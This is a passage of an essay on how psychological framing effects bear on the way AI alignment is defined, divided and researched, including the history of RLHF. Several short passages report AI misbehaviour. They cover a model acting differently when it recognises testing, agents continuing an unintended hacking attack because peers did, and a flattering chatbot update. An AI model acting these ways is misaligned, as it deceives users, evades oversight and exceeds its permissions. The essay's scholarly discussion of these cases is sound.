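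The effect comes partly from what each description leaves out. The first group read that A would save 200 people but not what would happen to the other 400, while the description of B covered both outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 variants on 906 people online and 521 students, and reported that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention. But in a larger replication by DeKay in 2026, which FORRT also lists, some effect remained among the 477 people who read complete and matching descriptions. Selective descriptions probably matter more for research than this remaining effect, because two statements of a research problem are seldom equivalent and usually mention different things.

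Splitting a problem in two can also change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both. They could take a certain $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000. They could also accept a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3% did the opposite, which is better:

- certain gain and gambled loss: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
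- gambled gain and certain loss: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

When 86 other people saw the totals, all of them chose the better pair. This is a small example of the risk in decomposing a problem, since each part of a plan can look sensible on its own even when the combined plan is worse than an alternative.

Tversky and Kahneman also mention an unpublished study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it more when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked half the time. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. If they divide a danger into two equally likely kinds of failure, a method that eliminates one kind may look more impressive than one that halves the chance of each, though both methods reduce the total risk equally.

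### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

The metaphor used to describe a problem can change the solutions people suggest, even when the facts stay the same. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures in both versions. Among those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them.

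A version that differed by a single word gave a similar result, 71% against 54%. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference, so just having the word in mind wasn't enough.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. People ranked five measures from the follow-up study *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. The metaphor made no difference in any experiment, including one with 1,026 people. Reading about crime moved people toward enforcement, whichever word the report used.

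Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered that the meaning of one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated these schemes 59 on average in 2011 and 37 in 2014. The researchers combined part of the largest replication with a new experiment of their own and counted the schemes as reform. On that count, 34.0% of people who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read about a virus. Counting the schemes as enforcement, as before, reversed the difference.

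Reclassifying answers after seeing them makes it easier to find the expected result, so their other new experiment is more convincing. It asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education, without the neighbourhood watch option. Patrols received 61.0% of the choices when crime was described as a beast and 53.4% when it was described as a virus. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the gap between the parties was almost three times as large as the gap between the metaphors.

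Other studies have also found little or no effect. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, report replicating the effect with 115 people, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they included answers that mixed both kinds of remedy. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) found no overall effect of describing the pandemic as a war.

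*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the broadest estimate, combining 91 studies with 34,783 participants. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, so a typical reader of the metaphorical version would score higher than about 54% of those who read a plain version, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average was 0.04 in studies that changed only the metaphorical words, and 0.22 in studies where the comparison shaped the whole message, for example by treating an election as a contest of strategies throughout. The 0.22 figure is more relevant to research, because a field's account of its problem shapes whole papers. It is still a small effect, and Brugman and colleagues found some signs that unpublished null results may have inflated the averages.

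### Twenty-nine teams with one question

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who had a few minutes and no reason to care about the answer. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, a test with professional researchers. They gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

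The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds and 2 means the odds are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine didn't. The teams' prior beliefs, their expertise and other teams' ratings of their work didn't explain the spread, so it can't easily be attributed to bias or incompetence.

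Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and concluded that the main cause was an unclear question, since "more likely" can mean several things. Suppose that dark-skinned players more often play in defence, and that defenders get more red cards. A team that wants to know who gets more cards should leave positions out of the calculation, but a team that wants to know whether a referee treats two players differently for the same foul should try to compare players in the same position. The two teams could report different numbers without either making a mistake.

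When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise meaning of the question and chose their methods to suit it, the results varied only within a narrow range. They ran these analyses themselves, so they didn't test whether 29 new teams would agree if given a clearer question. But their results do show that different readings of one sentence can produce a large disagreement that seems to be about evidence. Alignment researchers risk the same confusion when they argue about whether a method "works" without saying which version of the full problem they mean.

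### Discussing the problem before proposing solutions

People are often advised to put off proposing solutions until everyone understands the problem. The psychologist Robyn Dawes popularised this advice in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988), and Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended it on his blog in 2007. Dawes took it from Norman Maier, who studied how groups make decisions. Maier thought groups start proposing solutions almost at once, then argue about their merits while people grow attached to their own. He told groups to discuss the problem as thoroughly as possible before proposing any solutions.

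Dawes describes a role-play that Maier used to test this. Three workers of different ability rotate among three jobs on an assembly line. The most able worker likes rotating because it prevents boredom, and the least able goes along with it but struggles with the harder jobs. An efficiency expert says output would rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and each did the job that suited them. Groups not given Maier's instruction quickly began arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups given the instruction were much more likely to notice that the two abler workers could swap jobs while the third stayed on the easiest one, which would raise output by 19%.

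This is fairly weak support for a general rule. Maier wrote the role-play, so it had a good compromise for people to find, and everything they needed was in their instructions. Dawes thought the rule also helped when he led groups working on real problems, but admitted he had no objective way to judge their solutions.

In alignment, people often learn what the problem is by proposing solutions. Christiano and colleagues discovered the more careful human simulator only because a builder had suggested training against the simple one. A researcher could follow Maier's advice to discuss the problem before proposing solutions at the start of a project, when nobody is attached to a plan yet, and still expect the first few proposals to change how the problem is stated.

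### Wicked problems

People may be unable to fully describe some problems before thinking about solutions. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued this in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, where people know what they are looking for and can tell when they have found it.

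Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. If a planner says poverty is low income caused by a weak regional economy, the remedy is economic development. If the planner says it comes from a lack of skills, the remedy is education, and if it comes from poor health, the remedy is medical services. Each explanation of the problem selects a kind of solution, so no neutral description comes first. Rittel and Webber also discuss street crime, which people can blame on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity. The experiments with beasts and viruses tested whether a word could push people toward one of these explanations. Rittel and Webber make the stronger claim that a planner can't act without choosing an explanation.

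Their essay argues from cases in public planning, without experiments, and its division of problems into tame and wicked is too sharp. Chess looked hopeless to Poe before anyone thought of searching a tree of moves, so a problem can seem to lack a clear statement only because nobody has found one. Parts of alignment, such as estimating the accuracy of a particular small network, are well-defined mathematical problems, although some writers have called alignment a wicked problem.

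The diamond vault problem fits Rittel and Webber's description in one respect, because each way of stating it already suggests a solution. Blaming the camera suggests adding sensors, while blaming the model suggests getting it to report honestly. People can't choose between these statements through better engineering alone. They also need to ask which problem would remain if they fixed the other.

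### From a few minutes to many years

The effects of changing one word are the least likely to matter in a research field, because they are small even among people who see only one version, and researchers read rival accounts of their problem and have time to compare them. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) emphasise in their review of framing research that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. In the gambling experiment, everyone chose correctly after seeing the totals.

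Habits of method are a more serious concern because they may get worse over time. Crooks and McNeil saw flexibility decline over 40 short problems, and a researcher may practise one technique for a decade. Nobody knows whether the decline continues over that long, and experts also learn to recognise when a technique doesn't apply. But once a field has trained its students in one technique, there are further reasons to keep using it. Economists describe the same path dependence in technology.

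Data can correct a badly stated problem only if somebody collects the right data. In another of their 2011 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky let 178 people choose one topic to investigate before advising Addison. Of those who had read about a beast, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about a virus. The others chose schools or the economy. If a whole field did this for years, it would have a lot of data on policing and little on schools, and its evidence would seem to confirm that policing was the right thing to study. This was one small experiment, and the effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning.

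Critics help most when they work from a different statement of the problem. The 29 football teams commented on one another's methods and could revise them before submitting their results, but their answers still differed widely because nobody had settled what the question meant. Their situation is the closest here to real research, and it suggests that a question can stay unclear through months of competent criticism.

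An experiment could test this directly on alignment. Researchers who had never heard of the diamond vault would get the same description of the AI, the camera and the thief. Some would then read that the camera is at fault, and the others that the model is at fault for not reporting what it predicts. After a few weeks, judges who didn't know which explanation each person had read would sort the proposals by type and look for flaws. Half the participants could then read the other explanation and revise their work. If most of them switched to a new approach, the original wording would have done little lasting harm. AI agents could run a version of this experiment cheaply many times.

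## Which framings of alignment are disputed, and what does each leave out?

Without such an experiment, some of the best evidence comes from alignment researchers, who already define the problem in competing ways. They disagree about whether it has a solution, whether people can learn how to give an AI goals before deciding which goals to give it, whether one AI with one user is the right case to study, and how to divide up the work.

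### A puzzle with a solution

People who worry about an AI takeover often say that somebody should "solve the alignment problem". The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to a common way of understanding this, which they name after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they question five assumptions:

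- alignment is binary, so a system either has it or doesn't
- alignment is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world as gold does, whatever people choose to call it
- the problem is mainly technical or scientific
- people can realistically achieve alignment
- researchers can state clearly what to measure

Friederich and Dung say that each of these may be false, and argue that the framing may push public debate and decisions toward developing and releasing AI faster than is responsible.

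If alignment is a yes-or-no property that engineers can test for, a company whose model passes the test has no obvious reason to wait. The company can conclude much less from a test if alignment comes in degrees and depends on how people use the model. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 better fit the view that alignment comes in degrees, since the model's rate of misbehaviour varied with the scenario and with whether researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

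But some people who talk about solving alignment want to slow AI development down. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes MIRI's demand that all AI development stop until somebody has solved the problem. So whether talk of solving alignment speeds up deployment depends on who gets to declare the problem solved and what companies may do in the meantime.

Großmann instead objects that waiting for a solution could delay protections people need now. For example, developers and public offices could plan together for a flood of applications from AI agents. Großmann argues that people don't share one stable set of intentions for an AI to follow, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will follow a given set in every situation, and that even such a guarantee wouldn't protect society.

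Part of the case against guarantees is mathematical. Großmann cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every system able to run arbitrary programs, whether it has a given alignment property. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular system has the property. Programmers can prove that particular programs stop, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems, but doubts that a very low failure rate is good enough at scale. An assistant that fails in one conversation in a million and has 50 million conversations a day fails 50 times a day. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, since 50 rude replies would be a nuisance but even one successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster.

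*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to marriage, parenting and relations between countries, which people have to keep working at and never finish. Users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things from an AI, and what they want changes. One reader answered that a system that managed these different and changing wants well would be a solution. Installing a thermostat, for example, solves the problem of keeping a room warm, even though the temperature needs continual adjustment.

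Carlsmith's definition also answers part of the objection, because people could meet its conditions by a particular date. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an earlier set of his notes, includes the condition that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover.

Somebody still has to judge which forms of takeover are bad, and that judgement isn't purely technical. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that even experimental alignment research depends heavily on value judgements, and that the field handles them badly. For example, a developer who decides how many harmless requests a model may refuse in order to block a harmful one is weighing some people's convenience against other people's safety. Dung wants researchers to state their values openly and let outsiders, including the public, criticise them.

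AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also complains that superintelligence comes to seem more urgent than democratic governance. It notes that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The figure shows that alignment attracts money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to democratic governance.

### Aiming an AI before choosing its aims

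Deciding whose wishes should count is much less of an obstacle if it is treated as a separate problem. In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, often called intent alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition concerns its motives, not its knowledge or ability.

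This gives researchers a more limited task. They can study deception and hidden goals without first settling what people ought to want, and they can judge an AI without waiting to see how everything turns out. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm, a definition based on outcomes, unlike Christiano's, would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, even if it had done just what its developers intended.

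Wei Dai objected that the definition puts urgent problems outside the field. An AI with good motives could still damage people's values, for instance by inventing entertainment they can't resist, or by sincerely offering a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument. Rohin Shah thought a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how the AI could identify such actions before it knew what mattered to people. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, but thought that problem was further away.

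Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and regretted having called the excluded problems much less urgent. He still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives, so people could compare it with the others. That seems right, since giving Dai's problems another name doesn't make them less important. But people who hear that a company has "solved alignment" may not ask which problems the word leaves out.

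A more basic objection is that the two problems may not be separable. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, calls the belief that they are "content indifference". If this belief is true, engineers can perfect a method for giving an AI any goal, and society can choose the goal separately. Grietzer thinks it is just as plausible that each training method makes some goals easy to instil and others very hard. Training on users' ratings, for example, suits politeness much better than accuracy about things users can't check, so a developer who has settled on ratings has already ruled out some goals.

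Christiano's definition is a partial reply. The target is always whatever the person wants, so a method that could reach it would work for any content. But developers would need a method that reaches what the person wants, not merely what they approve of, and the diamond vault example shows how hard it can be to separate the two in training.

Grietzer also complains more broadly that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six problems, including preventing a takeover, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, getting it to do tasks as specified, and achieving good long-term outcomes for society. Anyone who treats one as central relies on a theory of how it relates to the rest. One such theory was that an AI that had learned human values would be both safe and good for the world. Grietzer replies that people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about,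 so complete knowledge of somebody's values may not be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because an AI can understand what people value without caring about it.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that progress on one of these problems can set back another. Training a model to make up fewer facts reduces misinformation, which people concerned with AI's effects on society want. But the same training might make the model more aware of its situation and better at scheming, which alarms people concerned with takeover. Jha and colleagues present this as a possibility to test by experiment, and they accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, helps with several problems at once.

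Some readers of Grietzer's essay defended using "alignment" broadly. One compared it to "ethics", which covers both deciding who gets a donated organ and asking whether moral claims can be true. The reply was that a broad label is useful until people misunderstand each other, as at a machine learning workshop where "alignment" mostly meant doing tasks reliably. Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by saying which system they want to align and with what, as Jha and colleagues recommend.

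### One AI and one user, or many of each

Intent alignment is about one AI and one person or organisation giving it instructions. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this single/single delegation and doubt that it would last long. Once somebody can safely delegate to a powerful AI, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and competitors can build their own, so many people end up delegating to many AIs.

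To see what the simplest case leaves out, imagine ten farmers who share an underground water supply. Each has an assistant that does exactly what its farmer wants. The supply refills by 100 units a day and each farmer wants 15, so the assistants pump 150 and the supply shrinks by 50 a day. Making each assistant more faithful to its farmer won't help. The farmers need an agreement, and assistants that can help them negotiate and keep it.

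Shutdown also gets harder. Even a perfect version of the shutdown button from the 2015 paper would cover only one agent and the agents it builds. Stopping all agents at once can be dangerous. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can cope when one doctor is off sick, but not when all of them are. Stopping only some agents can be dangerous too, just as it is unsafe for a pilot to take off when the air traffic controllers have stopped work.

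Critch and Krueger don't rank research directions, and they describe aligning one AI with one person as the first and simplest prerequisite for everything else. This research should help later research on many AIs, but their warning is mostly about timing, because companies could use it to release powerful systems before anyone understands how those systems affect one another. As a small precedent, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which involved trading algorithms owned by competing firms.

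In a separate assessment, Critch did rank research areas, using scores he called entirely subjective. He gave research on learning a person's preferences 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness to human survival. Reinforcement learning with multiple agents received only 2, so involving several agents wasn't enough for a high score. He also argued that work on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions would mostly lead to AI being released sooner. This is close to Friederich and Dung's worry about speed, but it concerns the results of the research rather than how people talk about it.

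An optimist can reply that people with good AI assistants would work out the rest by negotiating. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, to phase those chemicals out. They also mention the First World War, when armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders knew how to fight with them. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but recommend preparing for the harder one. The ozone case is less comforting if powerful AIs spread in much less than 14 years.

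Later experiments show that the concern is realistic. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations out of models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single models did, but followed the principles less well. Großmann admits that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual models were already perfectly aligned. Someone who favours the simplest case could therefore say that the individual models needed more work.

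The same ambiguity appears in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents continued an attack they recognised as unintended, and one gave as a reason that its peers were doing it. An agent that was trying to do what its operators wanted would have stopped, whatever its peers did. But testing the agent that gave this reason on its own might not have revealed that it would follow the others.

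### Disagreement about the parts

The value of Arbital's advice to work on one subproblem depends on how good the list of subproblems is, and a critic questioned that list in the comments. Yudkowsky, who wrote the page, attributed act-based agents to the critic in his reply. Act-based agents are Christiano's idea, so the critic was almost certainly Christiano.

The critic had two approaches in mind. Act-based agents choose each action based on what their user would want, and have no long-term goal of their own. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what somebody wants from how they behave. The critic expected both to look like attempts to solve everything at once, because their parts "don't line up" with the parts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues recognised.

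To show how this feels, the critic imagined a community that thinks about AI safety as a list of things a robot might do wrong, such as injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor tells the community that it needs a better account of logical uncertainty, the subject of *Logical Induction*. The members are baffled, so the visitor explains a long research agenda. They still don't know what to make of it, and suggest starting with a subproblem, like stopping robots from injuring people.

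The comparison illustrates a real problem, though the critic called it unfair. Researchers who accept only contributions that fit their list may turn away someone whose approach would replace it. Shah gives two lists that divide the work differently. The first is to define the behaviour people want from an AI and then get the AI to produce it. The second is to make an AI that tries to do what people want and make it competent enough to succeed. Half of a complete definition of good behaviour would be a lot of progress on the first list, but the definition may hardly matter on the second, because a well-motivated AI could help people work it out.

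Yudkowsky thought the objection was strong and edited the page to aim it more clearly at cranks. He meant it for people, some of them prestigious, who think of a complete solution in 15 seconds. He worried that act-based agents were too simple an idea to solve as much as was claimed for them, but he did not object to somebody developing an approach over time and defending it in detail. The critic then asked which proposal a newcomer could find a hole in, since results on logical uncertainty had little direct connection to safety. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference, the flawed remedy for the shutdown problem.

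Yudkowsky's demand for refutable claims still holds despite the objection, but a claim can be refutable without fitting anyone's list. The builder and the breaker in the vault report need to agree on what counts as failure, but they don't need to agree beforehand on how to divide the work.

### One flattering assistant

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people. According to *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, positive feedback from users had produced this behaviour, and many users still rated the model highly. Suppose Maya asks a similar assistant about her weak plan to open a restaurant, and it tells her the plan is brilliant.

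Someone who sees alignment as a technical puzzle would measure an assistant's flattery and train it away. The AI agents in the trial by Chen and colleagues did this for a related fault, a model's tendency to give in to users' mistaken beliefs. If alignment is seen as continual maintenance, flattery would be expected to return with a later update, so developers would keep checking how people use the assistant after its release and be ready to withdraw it.

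Under intent alignment, the remedy depends on why the assistant praised the plan. If it could tell that the plan was weak but wanted a high rating, developers need to correct its motives. If it really thought the plan was good, it needs to know more about restaurants. Maya might also want only encouragement. An assistant that encourages her could then be aligned with her in Christiano's sense, so anyone who wants it to criticise the plan regardless is choosing its aims for her. Grietzer would add that developers may not be able to make honesty the aim while keeping users' ratings as the method.

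The choice of aims also has side effects. Jha and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce flattery by giving a model better access to facts, so that it can contradict its users more easily. But that could give developers more power over what people believe, and might also make the model more aware of its own situation. A model that never judges its users avoids giving developers that power, but leaves users' mistakes uncorrected.

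Suppose Maya has a business partner who wants to open a bakery instead. He asks his own assistant, which calls his plan brilliant too. Maya and her partner each become surer they are right, and their argument gets worse. Critch and Krueger's approach would be to build assistants that help two people find a plan they can both accept. It would also draw attention to the companies, because if honest assistants lose customers to flattering ones, a company may need its competitors to adopt the same standard before it can make its own assistant honest.

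How people divide the problem also affects the remedy. A team that works from a list of harms might build separate safeguards against bad financial advice, bad medical advice and encouraging delusions. The assistant would then warn Maya about her restaurant but could still call her terrible novel a masterpiece. A team that separates what a model believes from what it reports would try to make the model's reports honest on every subject. The first team might see that as trying to solve everything at once.

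## Is a wrong framing expensive to correct later?

In its first week, a team that works from a list of harms could switch to training for honesty after a single meeting. After five years, it would have a separate test for each harm, specialists who had built careers on those tests, and customers who relied on the existing safeguards. It could still switch, but the specialists would need new skills and the company would have to set aside tests it had spent years improving.

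People who want to get the framing right early think the same happens to whole fields. Researchers choose measures that fit how they have stated the problem. Employers then hire people who are good at improving results on those measures, and companies build products on the results. Each year, everyone would lose more by restating the problem. Alignment has an extra danger, because a mistake might show only after a powerful system is in use, when people may no longer be able to correct it.

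TsviBT writes that people often go for years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they work on, and by then they have built their research lives around them. The advice is to investigate key questions early and often, because researchers who hold a wrong assumption keep missing all the work it prevents them from seeing. TsviBT acknowledges giving no evidence for this advice, so the case for it has to rest on other sources.

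### How an early lead becomes permanent

Economists have studied a similar pattern in technology. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people use it. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and they arrive in random order. Arthur proved that one technology eventually gets so far ahead that every newcomer chooses it, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains.

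Suppose the technologies are two research methods, A and B, and each newcomer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8. Every existing user of A adds 0.5 to its value, for example by writing software or teaching a course. Every user of B adds 1, because B has more room to improve. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five newcomers all prefer A. If they do, A is worth 8 + 5 × 0.5 = 10.5 to the next person who prefers B, while B is worth 10, so that person and everyone afterwards will choose A.

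At that point, a funder could win the newcomer over to B with a bonus of slightly more than 0.5. Once 40 people use A, it is worth 28 to the same kind of newcomer and B is still worth 10, so the bonus would have to be more than 18. If those 40 people had all chosen B, B would be worth 50. Yet each of them chose the method that was better for them at the time.

Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into an inefficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily get it out. Railways can get locked in because a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines share it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out. But the invented example assumes that each new user keeps adding value. If a research method runs out of easy results, newcomers may have more to gain from the neglected one.

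Arthur's model is about technology in general. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas in AI research often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications that training requires. The most popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited the rival approach of writing down facts and logical rules.

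Neural networks took off only after researchers repurposed graphics chips developed for video games and animation. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worries that chips designed for today's networks will hold back the next idea. For example, capsule networks, a different design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to alternatives to the transformer, but adds that good hardware also speeds up research on ideas that fit it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers respond by writing software for chips that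 don't exist yet, which helps create a market for them.

These cases show that tools can keep a field on one path for decades. They are weaker evidence about how much the field lost because, as Hooker admits, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### When a review is worth the delay

Even if a wrong framing gets more expensive every year, people shouldn't necessarily spend a long time choosing one. As an invented example, suppose a team has a 30% chance of starting with the wrong framing. If it finds out late, it loses 24 months. It could first spend three months reviewing the framing, which would catch half of such errors. On average, the review saves

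chance of a wrong framing × chance of catching it × cost of finding out late = 0.3 × 0.5 × 24 = 3.6 months

This is slightly more than the three months the review takes, so the review saves time overall. If it catches only a fifth of wrong framings, it saves 0.3 × 0.2 × 24 = 1.44 months, which is less than it takes. The team breaks even when the review catches about 42% of wrong framings.

The review can also lead the team to abandon a sound framing. If this happens to one sound framing in seven, and each mistake delays the work by six months, the expected delay is 0.7 × 1/7 × 6 = 0.6 months, which cancels the better review's 0.6-month advantage.

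The team may also discover a wrong framing through ordinary work. If it would notice 80% of wrong framings after six months of normal research, and lose only those six months, it would lose an average of 0.3 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24) = 2.88 months to wrong framings. Even a perfect three-month review would take more time than it saved. A one-week review is much easier to justify, since in the original example it would have to catch only about 3% of wrong framings to make up for the time it takes. TsviBT's advice to investigate early and often therefore makes more sense as a series of short checks than as one long review.

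The more harm a late discovery would do, the stronger the case for a review. If finding the error late set the work back 60 months, the review that catches only a fifth of errors would save 3.6 months and be worth doing. If finding it late led to a catastrophe, even a small chance of catching it could justify a long delay. But a review that can't detect the error saves nothing, however serious the error is.

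The case therefore depends on whether people can see the error before they do the work. Sometimes they can, as with the flaws in the shutdown button, but people noticed the more careful human simulator only after somebody had proposed a solution.

### From a first step to a chatbot

RLHF is the main alleged example of harmful misframing in alignment. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how research that began as a first step toward overseeing very capable AI became the basis of commercial chatbots.

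Around 2018, researchers had several proposals for overseeing AI whose work people couldn't easily check, including Irving's debate and Christiano's iterated amplification, which combines many models that imitate people into a more capable system. Before they could try them, they needed models that could learn from human judgements. They first used RLHF to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then moved on to language models.

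*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT model, describes RLHF as an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. It also acknowledges a disadvantage, that the researchers weren't directly facing the problems that arise only with such systems.

Meanwhile, another OpenAI team was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, remembers John Schulman presenting it as alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and somebody on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that its developers also presented as alignment research. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed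 RLHF to build a real chatbot."

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that most earlier alignment research was speculative, covered only part of the problem, or concerned very specialised systems. They thought researchers need "a good excuse" for not addressing a problem directly. They argued that the lack of capable, general AI had been such an excuse, but that large language models had removed it, so it was time to "tackle alignment directly". They defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

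A better assistant is direct progress if alignment means being helpful, honest and harmless, but only a starting point if it means controlling systems that people can't check. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable AI would be qualitatively different. They thought the best way to study that problem was to start with an aligned model at the current level of ability. If they managed to build one, they would test how well the methods scaled and try to break them. If they kept failing to build one, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for more caution.

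Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers were creating assistants to have something to align, rather than making existing assistants safer. Their definition of alignment research included making a model more useful and enforcing a company's rules about offensive content. Ngo adds that the step after RLHF, a principled way for people to check very capable AI, mostly never came. That is somewhat too harsh, since OpenAI tried to study this in its weak-to-strong experiments, but nobody has yet found a method that developers could rely on.

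In Ngo's account, some researchers worked on the hard part of alignment, while others worked on RLHF because it might lead to research on the hard part. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed for larger language models partly because RLHF needed them. People came to call all of this "alignment research", although each step in this chain of reasons made it easier to justify what a company wanted to do anyway. Ngo now thinks the term is beyond saving.

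### Who pays for leaving the path

Comments on Ngo's history show how Arthur's mechanism can work in a research field. Jan Kulveit says that his group in Prague noticed several obvious ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, and decided not to write about them. The group worked on the theory of agents instead, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks publishing the ideas might have made the group larger and its members richer and better known. (Its funding improved in 2026.)

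Commercial work also limits what other researchers can learn. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how people can oversee capable AI, now publishes less. Some of the work involves company secrets, and some makes models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who worry about helping competitors.

Criticism can also be risky. Ngo admits to voting down an essay about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. Wentworth's selection mechanism would have similar effects even if nobody were afraid, because people with results to show tend to stay in the field.

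Ngo also argues that an influential framing left out a possible solution. In 2016 Christiano argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AI with human-level general abilities that reveals nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought alignment researchers should prepare for this case. He contrasted it with the view, common at MIRI, that people would have to understand intelligence much better to build an AI they could align. Ngo thinks this contrast neglected a third possibility, in which companies build AI without understanding intelligence but researchers come to understand it better and use that knowledge to align the AI.

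The name made the confusion worse, because "prosaic AI alignment" can mean aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) looks back at the essay after ten years and writes that it became more or less the standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments". TsviBT warns about this. But Ngo also says the essay's prediction about technology has been right so far. Researchers may have taken on both a good forecast and too narrow an idea of the remedies.

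### Did the RLHF work make things worse?

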